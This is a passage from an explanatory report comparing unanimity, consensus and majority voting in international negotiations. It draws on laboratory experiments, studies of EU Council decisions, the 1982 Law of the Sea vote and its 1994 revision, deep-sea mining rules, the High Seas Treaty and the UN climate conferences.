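Agranov and colleagues also mention two findings that seem to weaken the usual case against unanimity. In Miller and Vanberg's later work, delays under unanimity did not depend on the size of the committee, although Buchanan and Tullock had expected large groups to suffer more. In another experiment, wasteful delays disappeared when members could talk before making proposals. Diplomats talk all the time, so experiments in which students cannot talk may exaggerate how long unanimity takes. But these committees were far smaller than a conference of 190 states.

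### Which rule people choose for themselves

Hoffer and Niederjohn asked 17 groups of five to agree on a point on a grid. Before each decision, the group chose how many votes to require. Each member wanted a different point and lost money for every unit of distance between that point and the one the group chose. The group also paid a fee for each vote the proposer collected. Over nine rounds, the researchers varied the loss per unit, which represented external costs, and the fee, which represented decision costs. The table shows how many votes out of five the participants wanted to require, on average.

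| Loss per unit of distance | Fee of $2 per vote | Fee of $1 per vote | Fee of $0.50 per vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 2.18 | 2.49 | 2.78 |
| $0.25 | 2.16 | 2.53 | 3.06 |
| $0.50 | 2.31 | 2.66 | 3.66 |

The overall pattern fits Buchanan and Tullock's theory, since people wanted to require more votes when an unwelcome decision would hurt more and when votes were cheap. But they paid much more attention to the fee than to the potential harm. At $2 a vote, making the harm five times as large hardly changed their answers. No group chose to require all five votes.

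Groups with easier rules also earned more, but this is weak evidence about treaties because the researchers charged for each vote, which made strict rules expensive by design. Participants also couldn't leave their group, whereas a government that dislikes the rule for a treaty conference can decline to attend.

### When members can stay out

In *Coalition Formation and Voting in Public Goods Games*, Dannenberg (2012) had participants decide whether to join a coalition that would pay for a public good, something that benefits everyone no matter who pays for it, such as a stable climate. Members then voted on how much each of them had to contribute. Some coalitions needed a unanimous vote, some a qualified majority and some a simple majority. Most earlier experiments had simply told members to contribute the amount that was best for the coalition, as Dannenberg (2010) points out in *Voting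 in International Environmental Agreements*.

Under unanimity, coalitions were relatively large and their members made moderate efforts. Under majority voting, members made very high efforts but few people joined. These effects roughly cancelled out, so participants' total welfare did not differ significantly between the rules.

The freedom to stay out explains this pattern. For example, a group of ten states might include four willing to make 10 units of effort each, four willing to make only 5, and two that will do nothing. Under unanimity, the moderate states can safely join because they can veto anything above 5. Eight members then make 5 units each, or 40 in total. Under majority voting, a moderate state may be committed to 10 units, so it stays out. The four keen states then vote for 10 each, so the total is again 40 and the climate result is the same, but four states carry the whole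 burden. The totals are equal only because of the numbers chosen here. With more keen states or less cautious moderates, majority voting would produce more effort in total.

A related experiment helps separate the effect of the voting rule from that of voluntary membership. Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm (2010), in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, let each member of a coalition propose a minimum contribution, and the lowest proposal became binding on all members. When all players had to take part, groups often came close to the best possible result. People were evidently willing to propose a high minimum as long as they knew everyone else would have to match it. When players could stay out, some did, and the members resented it and became less willing to contribute.

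Dannenberg and colleagues found that few players joined when the rules prescribed the contribution that was best for the members as a group, and that lowering this contribution did not attract more players. Membership and contributions both rose when the members could set the minimum themselves. This is some evidence that states may care about having a say in the terms as well as how demanding the terms are.

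### Did majority voting speed up European law?

The Council of the European Union, where ministers from the member states adopt laws, has a much larger record of real decisions. Some subjects require unanimity and others a qualified majority, which for most of the period researchers have studied meant about five-sevenths of the weighted votes. Historians long believed that this difference mattered little before 1987. In the Luxembourg Compromise of 1966, France insisted that members should not outvote one another on vital national interests, and most accounts held that real voting then stopped.

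*In the Shadow of the Vote* (Golub, 1999) tested this on 1,262 directives proposed between 1974 and 1995. A directive is a type of law that each member state must write into its own legislation. From 1974 to 1979, when majority voting had supposedly fallen out of use, proposals that a majority could adopt spent on average 74% less time in the Council than those that needed unanimity.

The advantage shrank after Margaret Thatcher became British prime minister in 1979 and began a long fight over the Community's budget. Proposals under majority rule then took more than four times as long as before, and the time saved compared with unanimity fell to 13%. Golub calls this the Thatcher effect, though the timing alone does not prove that she caused all of it.

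A treaty reform in 1987 extended majority voting, which by 1988 covered over 80% of new proposals for directives, but decisions did not get faster. Golub's main explanation is that the same reform gave the European Parliament a second reading of many laws, and proposals that went through this procedure took 147% longer. An extra stage of approval can use up all the time that an easier vote saves, and this matters for treaties because every one has to be ratified.

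Schulz and König (2000), in *Institutional Reform and Decision-Making Efficiency in the European Union*, reached a more favourable verdict on the reform. They studied 5,183 proposals for all types of binding law between 1984 and 1994, and estimated that proposals requiring unanimity were pending more than 4.8 times as long as the others. They explain this with a simple model. Say seven ministers want pollution limits of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 7, and the present limit is 2. Under unanimity nothing can change, because the first minister vetoes any increase and the others veto any cut. If five votes are enough, ministers 3 to 7 can raise the limit. Unanimity protects any existing limit from 1 to 7, while the five-vote rule protects only those from 3 to 5. Schulz and König assume that a wider range of protected policies also slows decisions, because ministers need more time to win over the objectors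 with concessions.

They criticise Golub for studying only directives, which made up less than a fifth of European laws, and for not allowing for differences between policy areas. Their own sample has the opposite weakness, because more than two-thirds of it concerned farming and trade, where much of the legislation was routine. It may therefore be less useful for understanding the kind of dispute that holds up a treaty.

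Neither study can fully separate the effect of the voting rule from that of the subject. Governments kept unanimity for matters they considered sensitive, such as tax, and these would probably have taken longer under any rule. One proposal on exemptions from value-added tax took almost ten years. Even so, Häge (2012) reports that existing studies agree that the possibility of a majority vote speeds up decisions. König (2007) found this too for the years 1984 to 1999, although the process as a whole was slowing down. Golub (2007) used better statistical methods and again found that majority voting sped up the most important legislation. Golub also found that decisions became faster as the Community admitted more members, which is further evidence against the idea that larger groups must be slower. But new members had to accept the existing laws before joining, so they were not a random addition.

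### A vote that nobody takes

Kleine (2008), in *All Roads Lead Away from Rome*, notes that European ministers almost never vote and look for unanimous agreement instead. Novak (2011), in *Qualified majority voting from the Single European Act to the present day*, found that the number of laws adopted after a formal vote had stayed low since the 1987 reform, and described a norm of getting the minority to join the majority. If majority voting saves time even though ministers rarely vote, the possibility of a vote must be affecting how they bargain, an effect Golub calls the shadow of the vote.

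Suppose a draft law would leave one member state worse off by 10. Under unanimity, that state can block the draft until the others offer it at least 10 in compensation. If a majority can adopt the draft and already supports it, the state will lose the full 10 by holding out. It does better to accept an exemption worth 4 and drop its objection, and the minutes then record a consensus. The others may offer the exemption even though they have enough votes, because they want the state to apply the law willingly and would like similar treatment when they are in the minority.

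The threat of being outvoted only influences ministers if they believe that somebody will call a vote. Golub found that decisions under majority rule became 91% slower after another treaty reform took effect in 1993, and suspected that a "veto culture" had developed in which governments no longer expected to outvote one another.

The shadow is weaker for treaty negotiators. A European law binds the governments that voted against it, and courts can enforce it, but at a treaty conference the state in the example could refuse the exemption, lose the vote and then not ratify. If staying out did it no harm, it would reject both the original terms, under which it would lose 10, and the softened terms, under which it would lose 6. If outsiders lost 8 in trade, it would join on the softened terms but not on the original ones. The European delegates who asked for optional provisions in the tax talks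 apparently thought that their countries would lose something by staying out or by obstructing the talks.

Maggi and Morelli (2006), in *Self-Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, argue that this lack of enforcement helps explain why unanimity is so common among states. Since nobody can force a sovereign government to obey a decision, a voting rule works only if the losers find it worthwhile to comply. Suppose a government loses 10 by obeying one unwelcome decision but gains 3 a year from the organisation, which would collapse if members stopped obeying. The government should comply if it expects the organisation to last at least four more years. European ministers were adopting more than 500 laws a year by the mid-1980s, so a country that lost on one could expect to win on many others. A country outvoted at a conference that meets to write a single treaty does not have that prospect.

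### Counting states, weights or blocs

A threshold also depends on what the conference counts. Posner describes a "bewildering variety" of rules in international organisations, including weighted votes, vetoes for certain members and chambers that vote separately. To compare the main options, suppose ten states are negotiating over emissions. Three large states each produce 25% of the total, and seven small ones together produce the remaining 25%.

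| Rule | Fewest states that can adopt a text | Their share of emissions | Fewest states that can block one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of all states | Any seven, including the seven small ones | As little as 25% | Any four |
| Two-thirds of votes, weighted by emissions | The three large ones | 75% | Two large ones |
| A simple majority of each group | Two large and four small ones | 64% | Two large ones, or four small ones |

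Requiring the approval of two-thirds of all states is the simplest rule and treats states as equals. But it lets the small states adopt a text over the objections of all three large ones, which produce most of the emissions. The rule makes sense when any seven members could make the treaty work, or when the others are likely to join later.

Weighted votes ensure that any text that passes has the support of states that matter to the problem. But the seven small states become almost irrelevant, since they can't block anything even if they all vote together. Governments also have to agree on the weights, and they seldom follow a formula strictly. After the European Community first admitted new members in 1973, Germany had ten votes and Luxembourg two, although Germany had well over a hundred times as many people. The weights can also become outdated, for example if one state's emissions double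 while its votes stay the same.

Requiring a separate majority in each group protects both. The European Union now uses a version of this rule for most of its laws, which need the support of 55% of member states, containing 65% of the population. The ozone treaty's parties can likewise settle some disputes by a vote that needs majorities of both developed and developing countries. But either group can then block a text, so the rule works best when each contains some states that are willing to compromise. States also have a reason to fight over who belongs to which group. A large state that expects to be outvoted by other large states might insist on being counted with the small ones.

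None of these rules measures how much a state cares. A text can pass by simple majority if sixty states would gain 1 each and forty would lose 5 each, a net loss of 140. *Preventing the Tyranny of the Majority* (Engelmann, Grüner and colleagues, 2017) describes supermajorities as protection against such decisions. A two-thirds rule would block this text, but it would also block one that let the sixty gain 5 each while the forty lost only 1 each.

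Posner and Sykes, in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, find all the existing systems unsatisfactory for similar reasons, and suggest that quadratic voting could in theory do better. Each state would have a budget of credits and spend the square of the number of votes it cast, so one vote would take 1 credit, two would take 4 and five would take 25. A state could cast many votes on the few questions it cares about most, but only by giving up influence elsewhere. Posner and Sykes concede that the idea may be too unfamiliar for governments to adopt soon. It would also be hard to use at a conference with only one text to vote on, because a state would have no reason to save its budget unless votes cost real money.

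## Whether to vote over the objections of major powers: the Law of the Sea

A conference with a two-thirds rule can adopt a treaty that some major powers oppose. The Third UN Conference on the Law of the Sea did this in April 1982, after more than eight years of trying to avoid a vote. Its treaty covers nearly every use of the oceans, from fishing to the passage of warships, and delegates had agreed on almost all of its 320 articles. They voted because they could not agree on Part XI, the rules for mining the deep seabed.

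Two earlier conferences had shown the weaknesses of voting. In 1958 governments adopted four separate treaties on the sea, but most newly independent states did not join them, as Treves notes in *United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea*. In 1960 a compromise on territorial waters and fishing limits fell one vote short of two-thirds, and the conference settled nothing.

### Rules that put off a vote

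The General Assembly attached a "gentleman's agreement" to the third conference. States were to make every effort to reach consensus, and were not to vote on matters of substance until they had exhausted those efforts. The conference still had to write rules to put this into practice, and it had not adopted any when its first session ended in December 1973.

The conference's president, Shirley Amerasinghe of Sri Lanka, proposed that delegates settle the rules by 27 June 1974, by vote if necessary. The official record, the United Nations' *13th plenary meeting* (1973), shows that the American delegate worried about voting so early. Amerasinghe replied that the date itself would encourage delegates to reach a consensus. They reached one on 27 June, according to a note with the published rules (United Nations, 1974). A delegation that held out past that date could expect to lose a vote, so it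 had little to gain by waiting. A treaty is a harder case, because states that lose the vote can refuse to ratify it.

The rules made a vote possible but slow:

- When a matter of substance first came up for a vote, any fifteen delegations could delay it for up to ten days while the president looked for a compromise.
- The conference then had to decide that it had exhausted all efforts to reach general agreement.
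- A text needed two-thirds of the states voting, and those in favour had to include a majority of all the states taking part in the session.

The last condition limited the effect of abstentions. If 157 states took part, a text needed at least 79 yes votes, however many abstained.

The two-thirds rule affected the talks long before anyone used it. States with long coastlines wanted control over the fish and oil near their shores, while landlocked states and those with little coast wanted a share. Canada's ambassador, Beesley, recalled in *The Negotiating Strategy of UNCLOS III* (1983) that the two groups used to call out how many members they had. Each wanted to show that it had enough votes to block a proposal, so the other would have to negotiate. If 150 states voted, 51 could block. Under a simple majority rule, the larger group might have gone ahead alone.

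### One package and one draft

Delegates treated the whole treaty as a package deal, as in the later trade rounds. Canada had ratified only one of the four 1958 treaties, the one it liked, and Beesley says delegates wanted to prevent such choices this time. They therefore wrote a single treaty and eventually banned reservations, the statements by which a state exempts itself from particular rules.

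The package made some large trades possible. Many coastal states wanted territorial waters twelve miles wide, which would cover important straits. Naval powers could accept this if their ships and aircraft kept a right of passage. Coastal states also gained control of resources out to 200 miles, and developing countries expected a share of the minerals beyond that limit.

But the package also slowed the work, because delegates did not want to finalize any part until they could see the rest. The committee responsible for the treaty's legal drafting, chaired by Beesley, had to wait for years and then do most of its work in a hurry. It recommended between six and seven thousand changes, and the conference accepted over 99% of them.

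The conference had also started without a basic draft. In 1975, after six weeks of deadlock in Geneva, delegates asked the chairs of the three main committees to write one, according to Lake's *Report on the Third Session of the U.N. Conference*. Buzan's *Negotiating by Consensus* (1981) explains that this single negotiating text helped because it replaced each camp's rival versions with one version of every article. It committed nobody, so delegates could work from it without conceding anything.

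This gave the chairs a lot of influence over the content. In 1977 the chair of the seabed committee, Paul Engo of Cameroon, revised a compromise on mining after private consultations, and the American delegation rejected the result. The next year, the conference decided that no chair could change the draft alone. A revision had to come out of the negotiations or have widespread support in the full conference.

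That safeguard also made the draft harder to change. A government that disliked an article had to persuade many others to remove it, even if it had never agreed to the article. By 1981 most of the draft had consensus behind it, and Beesley estimates that delegates negotiated at least 97% of the final articles by consensus. Beesley strongly supported the treaty, but even the American government accepted most of its provisions.

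### The quarrel over seabed mining

Parts of the deep ocean floor are covered with potato-sized nodules of rock that contain nickel, copper and cobalt. In 1967 Malta's ambassador, Arvid Pardo, proposed treating them as the "common heritage of mankind", and in 1970 the General Assembly agreed. Developing countries, negotiating as the Group of 77, wanted an international authority to mine the seabed and share the proceeds. The United States and other industrial countries wanted secure access for their companies.

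The compromise in Part XI combined the two. A company that wanted to mine would propose two sites, and the new International Seabed Authority would keep one for developing countries or for its own mining company, the Enterprise. Member states would help finance the Enterprise, and private miners would have to sell it their technology. Limits on production would protect countries that mined the same metals on land.

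The United States had helped build this compromise under earlier presidents. In March 1981 the new president, Ronald Reagan, announced a review of the whole draft, which slowed the next two sessions. He reported the results on 29 January 1982 in a statement reprinted in *Perspectives on U.S. Policy Toward the Law of the Sea* (Buderi and Caron 1985). He said most of the draft was acceptable but the mining rules had to change. Among other things, he wanted a larger American role in decisions, no compulsory sale of technology, and no amendments that could bind the United States without the Senate's consent.

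The American delegation then proposed sixty-six pages of amendments. The introduction to Buderi and Caron attributes the delegation's firmness partly to a belief that the United States could enjoy most of the treaty's benefits without joining. If so, the package deal gave the United States much less reason to compromise than before.

Suppose a naval power values free passage through straits at 30 and expects to lose 10 from the mining rules. If only members can count on free passage, joining is worth 20. But if it thinks it has an 80% chance of keeping free passage anyway, staying out is worth 24 (80% of 30), so it stays out. Reagan acted on much the same reasoning in March 1983, when he announced that the United States would follow the treaty's rules on navigation and claimed a 200-mile zone.

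### The vote of April 1982

In August 1981, while the American review was still under way, the conference approved a five-stage timetable for finishing the following spring. The deadline was soft, since delegates could have added another year. But many had worked on the text since 1974 and had no assurance that the American position would soften.

The United Nations' *168th Plenary meeting* (1982) records that delegations had submitted thirty amendments by mid-April 1982. The conference postponed voting on them while its new president, Tommy Koh of Singapore, looked for an agreement. About a dozen smaller developed countries, including Canada, Australia and the Nordic states, sought a middle position on mining. Koh reported on his efforts on 23 April, according to the United Nations' *174th Plenary meeting* (1982). The conference then accepted that it could not reach consensus. Some delegations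 withdrew their amendments, and the few amendments put to a vote all failed.

On the last day, 30 April, the Group of 77 offered to accept late changes that went further than it liked if the conference adopted the treaty by consensus. Koh then read out a letter from the American delegation requesting a roll-call vote. The United Nations' *181st Plenary meeting* (1982) records both the offer and the letter. The developing countries already had the votes to adopt the treaty, but they were willing to make concessions for consensus because they needed American companies and money to make the mining rules work.

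The conference adopted the treaty by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission's *Report on the Participation by the IOC Representative in the Eleventh Session* (1982) lists the states that did not support it:

| Vote | States |
|---|---|
| Against | Israel, Turkey, United States, Venezuela |
| Abstaining (Western Europe) | Belgium, Italy, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Spain, United Kingdom, West Germany |
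| Abstaining (Soviet bloc) | Bulgaria, Byelorussia, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary, Mongolia, Poland, Ukraine, USSR |
| Abstaining (other) | Thailand |

Only one of the four opponents voted no because of the mining rules. Israel objected to the standing the package gave the Palestine Liberation Organization, according to JTA's *Israel and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea*. Turkey and Venezuela had disputes with their neighbours over sea boundaries, and because the treaty banned reservations, they could not join without accepting its boundary rules. The package deal held the treaty together, but it also gave states that objected to one part a reason to reject the whole treaty.

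The abstentions did not affect the two-thirds majority, but they were serious because the abstainers included several of the few countries with the money and technology to mine the seabed. France and Japan, which also had mining interests, voted yes.

### Twelve years to undo one part

The Soviet Union and several other abstainers signed the treaty within two years, but the United States, Britain and West Germany did not. In 1984 eight industrial countries agreed to avoid overlapping claims to mining sites. Some of them, including France and Japan, had signed the treaty but were delaying ratification. Multinational Monitor's *Law of the Sea "No" From U.S. Burns U.N* (1982) reported that the American position disturbed some mining companies, which may have worried that banks would not finance a mine without an internationally recognised claim.

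The treaty would enter into force a year after its sixtieth ratification, which came in November 1993. Almost all of the sixty were from developing countries. Members now had a hard deadline. If nothing changed by November 1994, they would have to set up and pay for a mining authority without most of the countries that were able to mine.

UN secretaries-general had been holding informal talks on Part XI since 1990. With the treaty about to take effect, negotiators finished a second agreement, and the General Assembly adopted it on 28 July 1994 by 121 votes to none, with seven abstentions. Governments called it an agreement on "implementation", but it rewrote the mining rules:

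| Subject | Rules of 1982 | Rules after 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Miners must sell it to the Enterprise | No such duty |
| The Enterprise | Members help finance its first mine | Begins through joint ventures, with no duty to finance a mine |
| Production | Limits to protect mines on land | No limits |
| Changing the mining system | After a review, three-quarters of members could bind the rest | No such power |
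| Substantive votes in the Authority's Council | Two-thirds, three-quarters or consensus, depending on the subject | Usually two-thirds if consensus fails, but a majority of any one interest group can block |

The changes met most of the demands that Reagan had made in 1982. In the earlier example, they would reduce the naval power's loss under the mining rules from 10 to perhaps 3. Joining would then be worth 27, while staying out would still be worth 24. Germany and Italy soon joined, followed by France and Japan in 1996 and Britain and Russia in 1997. President Clinton sent both agreements to the US Senate in 1994, but it has never approved them. The Authority now has 171 member states plus the European Union, according to RIFS's *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?* (2026).

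### Did the vote save the treaty?

The best defence of the vote is that it saved a good treaty from one government's change of mind. Reagan remained president until January 1989, so a conference that insisted on consensus might have waited seven years or more. It could also have lost agreements it had already reached. The compromise on straits depended on coastal states believing they would get the rest of the package, and those states might have reopened it if the talks had dragged on.

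Adoption also gave governments a fixed text to use before it became binding. Many wrote the new limits into their own laws, and the United States followed most of the rules without joining. Treves thinks it is now fair to presume that the rules, except those setting up institutions, are customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined. But the vote was only partly responsible for this, because states had already agreed on these rules by consensus.

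Critics of the vote can point to Part XI, where the majority outvoted the countries it needed and had to give in to them twelve years later. Beesley wrote that agreements reached by simply outvoting a minority "do not last", and the treaty's history partly supports him, since the only part that did not survive was the one that lacked consensus. But Part XI was also the hardest subject, so it might have needed rewriting under any voting rule.

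It is also unclear whether more negotiating time would have produced the 1994 terms sooner. Between the vote and 1994, metal prices stayed low, the Cold War ended, and many developing countries became more sympathetic to private business. Giving up a planned international mining company was much easier once large profits from the seabed seemed unlikely. Negotiators who kept talking through the 1980s would have had to wait for most of these changes too.

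The conference might instead have adopted everything except Part XI and left mining for later. This would have removed the American objection, but the Group of 77 had accepted other parts of the treaty partly in return for the mining rules. Once the naval powers had their right of passage, they would have had less reason to offer anything on mining.

Overall, the vote was probably a good choice, but the majority was lucky. The mistake in Part XI meant twelve years without workable rules, which did little damage because nobody was ready to mine commercially in the 1980s. If mining had been profitable in 1985, companies might have worked the best sites under national licences, and a new agreement in 1994 would have come too late to share the proceeds. Voting over a major power's objection is much more dangerous when that state can cause serious harm before the others have time to fix the text.

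### A two-year deadline for mining rules

The 1982 treaty created the Authority but left it to write detailed rules for commercial mining, known as the mining code. The 1994 agreement added a clause to protect would-be miners from indefinite delay. Once a member state gives notice that one of its companies intends to apply to mine, the Authority's Council has two years to finish the code. If the Council misses that deadline and an application is pending, it must "consider and provisionally approve" the application under whatever rules exist.

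One government can therefore trigger the deadline for everyone. Nauru, a Pacific island state with about 12,000 people, did so in summer 2021 on behalf of Nauru Ocean Resources, a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company. The deadline fell on 9 July 2023.

The clause looks like a strong deadline, because missing it is supposed to have a consequence that opponents of mining want to avoid. But the Council can adopt the code only by consensus, so any of its 36 members can block it. Members also disagreed about whether they would have to approve an application or could consider it and refuse. They had not settled this by spring 2023, as PINA's *Deep-sea mining meeting closes without resolving whether mining can start in July* (2023) reported.

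The deadline passed with no code and no mining application. The Council set a new target of 2025, which it could move whenever it liked. This outcome was better for governments that opposed mining than agreeing to a code, which would have made mining easier to approve. The clause would have put more pressure on them if an application had been waiting and everyone had agreed that the Council must approve it.

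The notice did get the Council to spend more time on the code. In July 2025 members finished a line-by-line reading of its 107 draft regulations, but *New deep sea mining rules lack consensus despite US pressure* (Bottollier-Depois, 2025) reports that they were still far from agreement. RIFS, a German research institute, reports that the code remained unfinished after the July 2026 meetings and that talks will continue into 2027. More than 40 governments now support a moratorium, according to *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026), by the campaign group Center for Biological Diversity. Some of their caution may be justified, since nobody has yet mined the deep seabed commercially and scientists know little about the damage mining would do.

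Instead of waiting, the company asked the American government in 2025 for permission to mine in international waters, under a law that Congress passed in 1980 while the treaty was still being negotiated. The United States never joined the treaty, so it does not accept that it needs the Authority's permission. Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reports that the company expects an answer by mid-December. Mathlouthi's *The plume carries no flag* (2026) argues that customary law still obliges the United States to prevent pollution and to assess environmental effects before mining starts.

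The Authority's members all defend its sole right to regulate this mining, but they disagree on how to respond. In July they discussed asking an international court for an opinion on the legal effects of mining outside the treaty, according to IISD's *Complexity and Controversy Dominate Talks on Deep Seabed Exploitation Rules* (2026). Two mining contractors, including Nauru Ocean Resources, have taken the Authority to the same court. This is the first such case the court has heard, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026).

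The United States can offer this way around the Authority because it still has not joined the treaty. The 1982 vote only partly explains this, since the Senate also failed to approve the treaty after other governments met most of the American objections in 1994. But delay is riskier now than it was in the 1980s, because a company is ready to mine and the United States, which is not bound by the Authority's rules, is willing to consider its application.

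### Consensus in the High Seas Treaty

In 2023 governments finished another treaty under the Law of the Sea, this one to protect wildlife in waters beyond any country's control. Its negotiators could also have adopted the text by a two-thirds vote if consensus failed, but they agreed on it in March, after the last session ran more than a day past its scheduled end, and adopted it by consensus on 19 June. Russia distanced itself from the result but did not force a vote. The treaty contains nothing like the 1982 mining rules, which would have required a few rich countries to finance a competitor to their own companies.

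Consensus was slow here too. Informal discussions began in the mid-2000s, and the formal conference took five years. The treaty entered into force in January 2026.

The negotiators required the treaty's parties to seek consensus on later decisions, but let them decide most matters of substance by a two-thirds vote if that fails. To create a protected area without consensus, the parties must first agree by a two-thirds vote that further efforts to reach it would be useless, and then approve the area by a three-quarters vote.

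A party that loses such a vote has 120 days to object, but only on limited grounds, such as being unable to comply in practice. It must then, as far as it can, take other measures that protect the area equally well. The right to object gives an outvoted government a way to remain in the treaty, an option the United States did not have in 1982. We don't yet know how often parties will use it. In mid-2025, governments were still working on the detailed rules for their meetings, using a draft in the United Nations' *Revised aid to discussions and negotiations* (2025).

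## What a deadline yields when every state can block: the climate talks

The governments that wrote the High Seas Treaty could have voted if consensus had failed, but governments at the UN climate talks can't, because they have never agreed on a voting rule. The 197 states and the European Union that belong to the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (1992) meet every year at a conference of the parties, or COP, and for more than thirty years they have made almost all their important decisions by consensus.

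### How the talks lost their voting rule

The first COP, in Berlin in 1995, was supposed to adopt rules of procedure. The secretariat's draft followed the usual UN formula, under which parties would seek consensus and, if every effort failed, could decide by a two-thirds vote. Depledge (2024), in *The challenge of consensus decision-making in UN climate negotiations*, describes how this routine clause, draft rule 42, caused a major dispute. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and other oil exporters wanted decisions to be made only by consensus. American lobbyists with links to fossil fuel and car companies advised them, and passed notes to their delegates so openly that the chair banned anyone without a government badge from the floor.

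The oil exporters were worried about what would follow the convention. Most parties already thought it too weak, and Germany and a group of small island states had proposed protocols with binding emission targets. If adopting a protocol required consensus, a few oil exporters could block it.

The United States and France also wanted a veto, insisting on consensus for decisions about money, which developing countries wanted to put to a vote. Many delegates were ready to accept a compromise requiring separate majorities of donors and recipients, but the United States and some European countries blocked it. The oil exporters then proposed deciding everything, including money, by a three-quarters vote, a rule that donors were certain to reject.

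Supporters of a voting rule could not force the issue, because the convention requires parties to adopt their rules of procedure by consensus. Angela Merkel, who presided in Berlin, could not threaten to put the rules to a vote the way the president of the Law of the Sea conference had. Parties have applied the other draft rules at every COP since without formally adopting them, but rule 42, on voting, is still in square brackets.

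Parties can still vote on a few matters. They can amend the convention by a three-quarters majority and settle some procedural disputes by a simple majority. In 2012 they argued at length over who should chair the talks on a new agreement. After a South African ambassador threatened to call a vote, they agreed on two co-chairs without one. In Berlin, delegates chose Bonn as the secretariat's home in three rounds of secret balloting, which the chair called an "informal confidential survey".

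### Who decides that there is consensus

The parties have never defined consensus, so the person chairing the meeting decides what counts as an objection. Petri and Karlas (2025), in *Climate Negotiations Under Scrutiny*, note that chairs have done this in different ways. Depledge describes these cases:

| Conference | Who objected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen, 2009 | Six countries | The conference did not adopt the text |
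| Cancún, 2010 | Bolivia | The president overruled Bolivia |
| Doha, 2012 | Russia, supported by Belarus and Ukraine | The president ignored Russia's request to speak and adopted the text |
| Paris, 2015 | Nicaragua asked to speak | The president adopted the text first |
| Katowice, 2018 | Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United States | They stopped the conference from welcoming a scientific report on 1.5°C of warming |

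In Cancún, Bolivia objected to the agreement because it thought the pledges were far too weak. Patricia Espinosa, the Mexican foreign minister, ruled that consensus did not mean unanimity and that one delegation had no right of veto. Her ruling stood because Bolivia was alone and nearly every other government wanted the agreement.

Overruling Russia two years later caused more trouble. In 2013 Russia demanded a full review of how the talks make decisions, and the dispute over whether to discuss it kept one of the two permanent committees from doing any work for a whole session. The text the president had pushed through in Doha extended the Kyoto Protocol's emission targets to 2020, but it could take effect only after three-quarters of the protocol's members ratified it. It entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered.

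A state considering an objection has to guess whether the chair will overrule it. Suppose the state would lose 10 under a proposed text, or 6 if it accepts a concession and stays silent. If it sees a one in four chance of being overruled, its expected loss from objecting is 2.5, so it objects. If the chance is three in four, the expected loss is 7.5, so it takes the concession. A bold chair can therefore have some of the effect of a voting rule. But the presidency changes every year, and Depledge thinks relying on the chair creates far more uncertainty, and more room for procedural disputes, than a voting rule would.

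### Copenhagen: a deadline without a text

In Bali in 2007, the parties gave themselves two years to reach a new agreement, which made the Copenhagen conference of December 2009 the deadline. Nothing would lapse if they missed it, though Kyoto's first targets were due to run out at the end of 2012.

Delegates arrived with two sets of drafts, both full of brackets marking disputed wording. More than a hundred presidents and prime ministers came for the last days, when there was still no text for them to approve. About two dozen of them wrote a short new text, the Copenhagen Accord, and the United States settled the last points with China, India, Brazil and South Africa. President Obama announced the deal to reporters before most delegations had seen it.

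When the Danish prime minister put the accord to the full conference in the middle of the night, six countries refused to accept it. Tuvalu considered it too weak, and others objected that a small group had written it without them. The conference only "took note" of the accord, which gave it no formal standing.

Copenhagen did less damage than it seemed to that night. The accord set a 2°C limit on warming, promised developing countries $100 billion a year by 2020 and asked governments to submit their own pledges within six weeks. Most large emitters did so, and a year later the Cancún conference formally adopted most of the accord's content. The main decisions were therefore only about a year late, although Copenhagen did lasting harm to trust among the parties.

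### Paris: the same rule and a similar date

In Durban in 2011, the parties set another deadline, 2015, for an agreement with legal force that would cover all countries and take effect from 2020. The Paris conference ran one day over schedule but met the deadline, adopting the agreement on 12 December 2015.

Both conferences worked by consensus towards a date the parties had set themselves, so neither the decision rule nor the deadline can explain why only Paris succeeded. One difference was preparation. The parties had four years to prepare for Paris instead of two, and by February 2015 they had a single draft of about ninety pages containing everyone's main proposals. It was unwieldy, but they had ten months to shorten it.

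The two largest emitters had also dealt with their differences in advance. In November 2014, thirteen months before the deadline, Presidents Obama and Xi announced their countries' targets together. In Copenhagen, American and Chinese leaders were still bargaining on the last night.

Each country chose its own pledge, and around 180 had submitted theirs before the Paris conference opened, so delegates didn't have to agree on how much anyone would cut. This probably did more than anything else to make consensus possible, since nearly 200 governments could hardly have approved one another's targets in two weeks. The idea of self-chosen pledges came largely from the Copenhagen Accord, but countries submitted those pledges after the Copenhagen conference.

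The French hosts learned from the Danes' mistakes. They invited presidents and prime ministers for the first day instead of the last, so that these leaders could give their ministers instructions. Foreign minister Laurent Fabius, who presided, consulted widely and avoided surprising delegates with a text that only a few governments had seen.

Even so, the agreement nearly failed over one word. The final draft said that developed countries "shall" take the lead with economy-wide targets for cutting emissions. American lawyers thought this would create a new legal duty requiring approval by two-thirds of the Senate, which Obama had no hope of getting. The Americans said earlier drafts had used "should". After a delay, a secretariat official read out the change in a list of technical corrections, and Fabius brought down the gavel before Nicaragua could speak.

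Two conferences are too few to show how much each of these differences mattered. Circumstances had also improved by 2015, because solar power had become much cheaper and China had its own reasons to burn less coal.

### Was Paris hollowed out?

Critics argue that the need for consensus kept real obligations out of the Paris Agreement. The treaty is binding, but it mostly binds states to a procedure. Each party must submit a pledge every five years, report on its progress and take domestic measures aimed at meeting the pledge, but it has no legal duty to achieve what it pledged. The treaty's compliance committee cannot punish anyone, and negotiators put the climate finance figure of $100 billion a year in an accompanying decision instead of the treaty.

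But the U.S. Senate mattered at least as much as the consensus rule. If a majority in Paris had adopted binding targets, the United States would not have ratified them, and China and India might well have stayed out too. Governments had tried binding targets in the Kyoto Protocol. The United States never joined, Canada withdrew when it was set to miss its target, and by the second commitment period the countries with targets produced only about 15% of the world's emissions.

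Consensus also gave some leverage to states that wanted a more ambitious agreement. Small island states and their allies got the parties to agree to pursue efforts to limit warming to 1.5°C, which went further than the 2009 accord.

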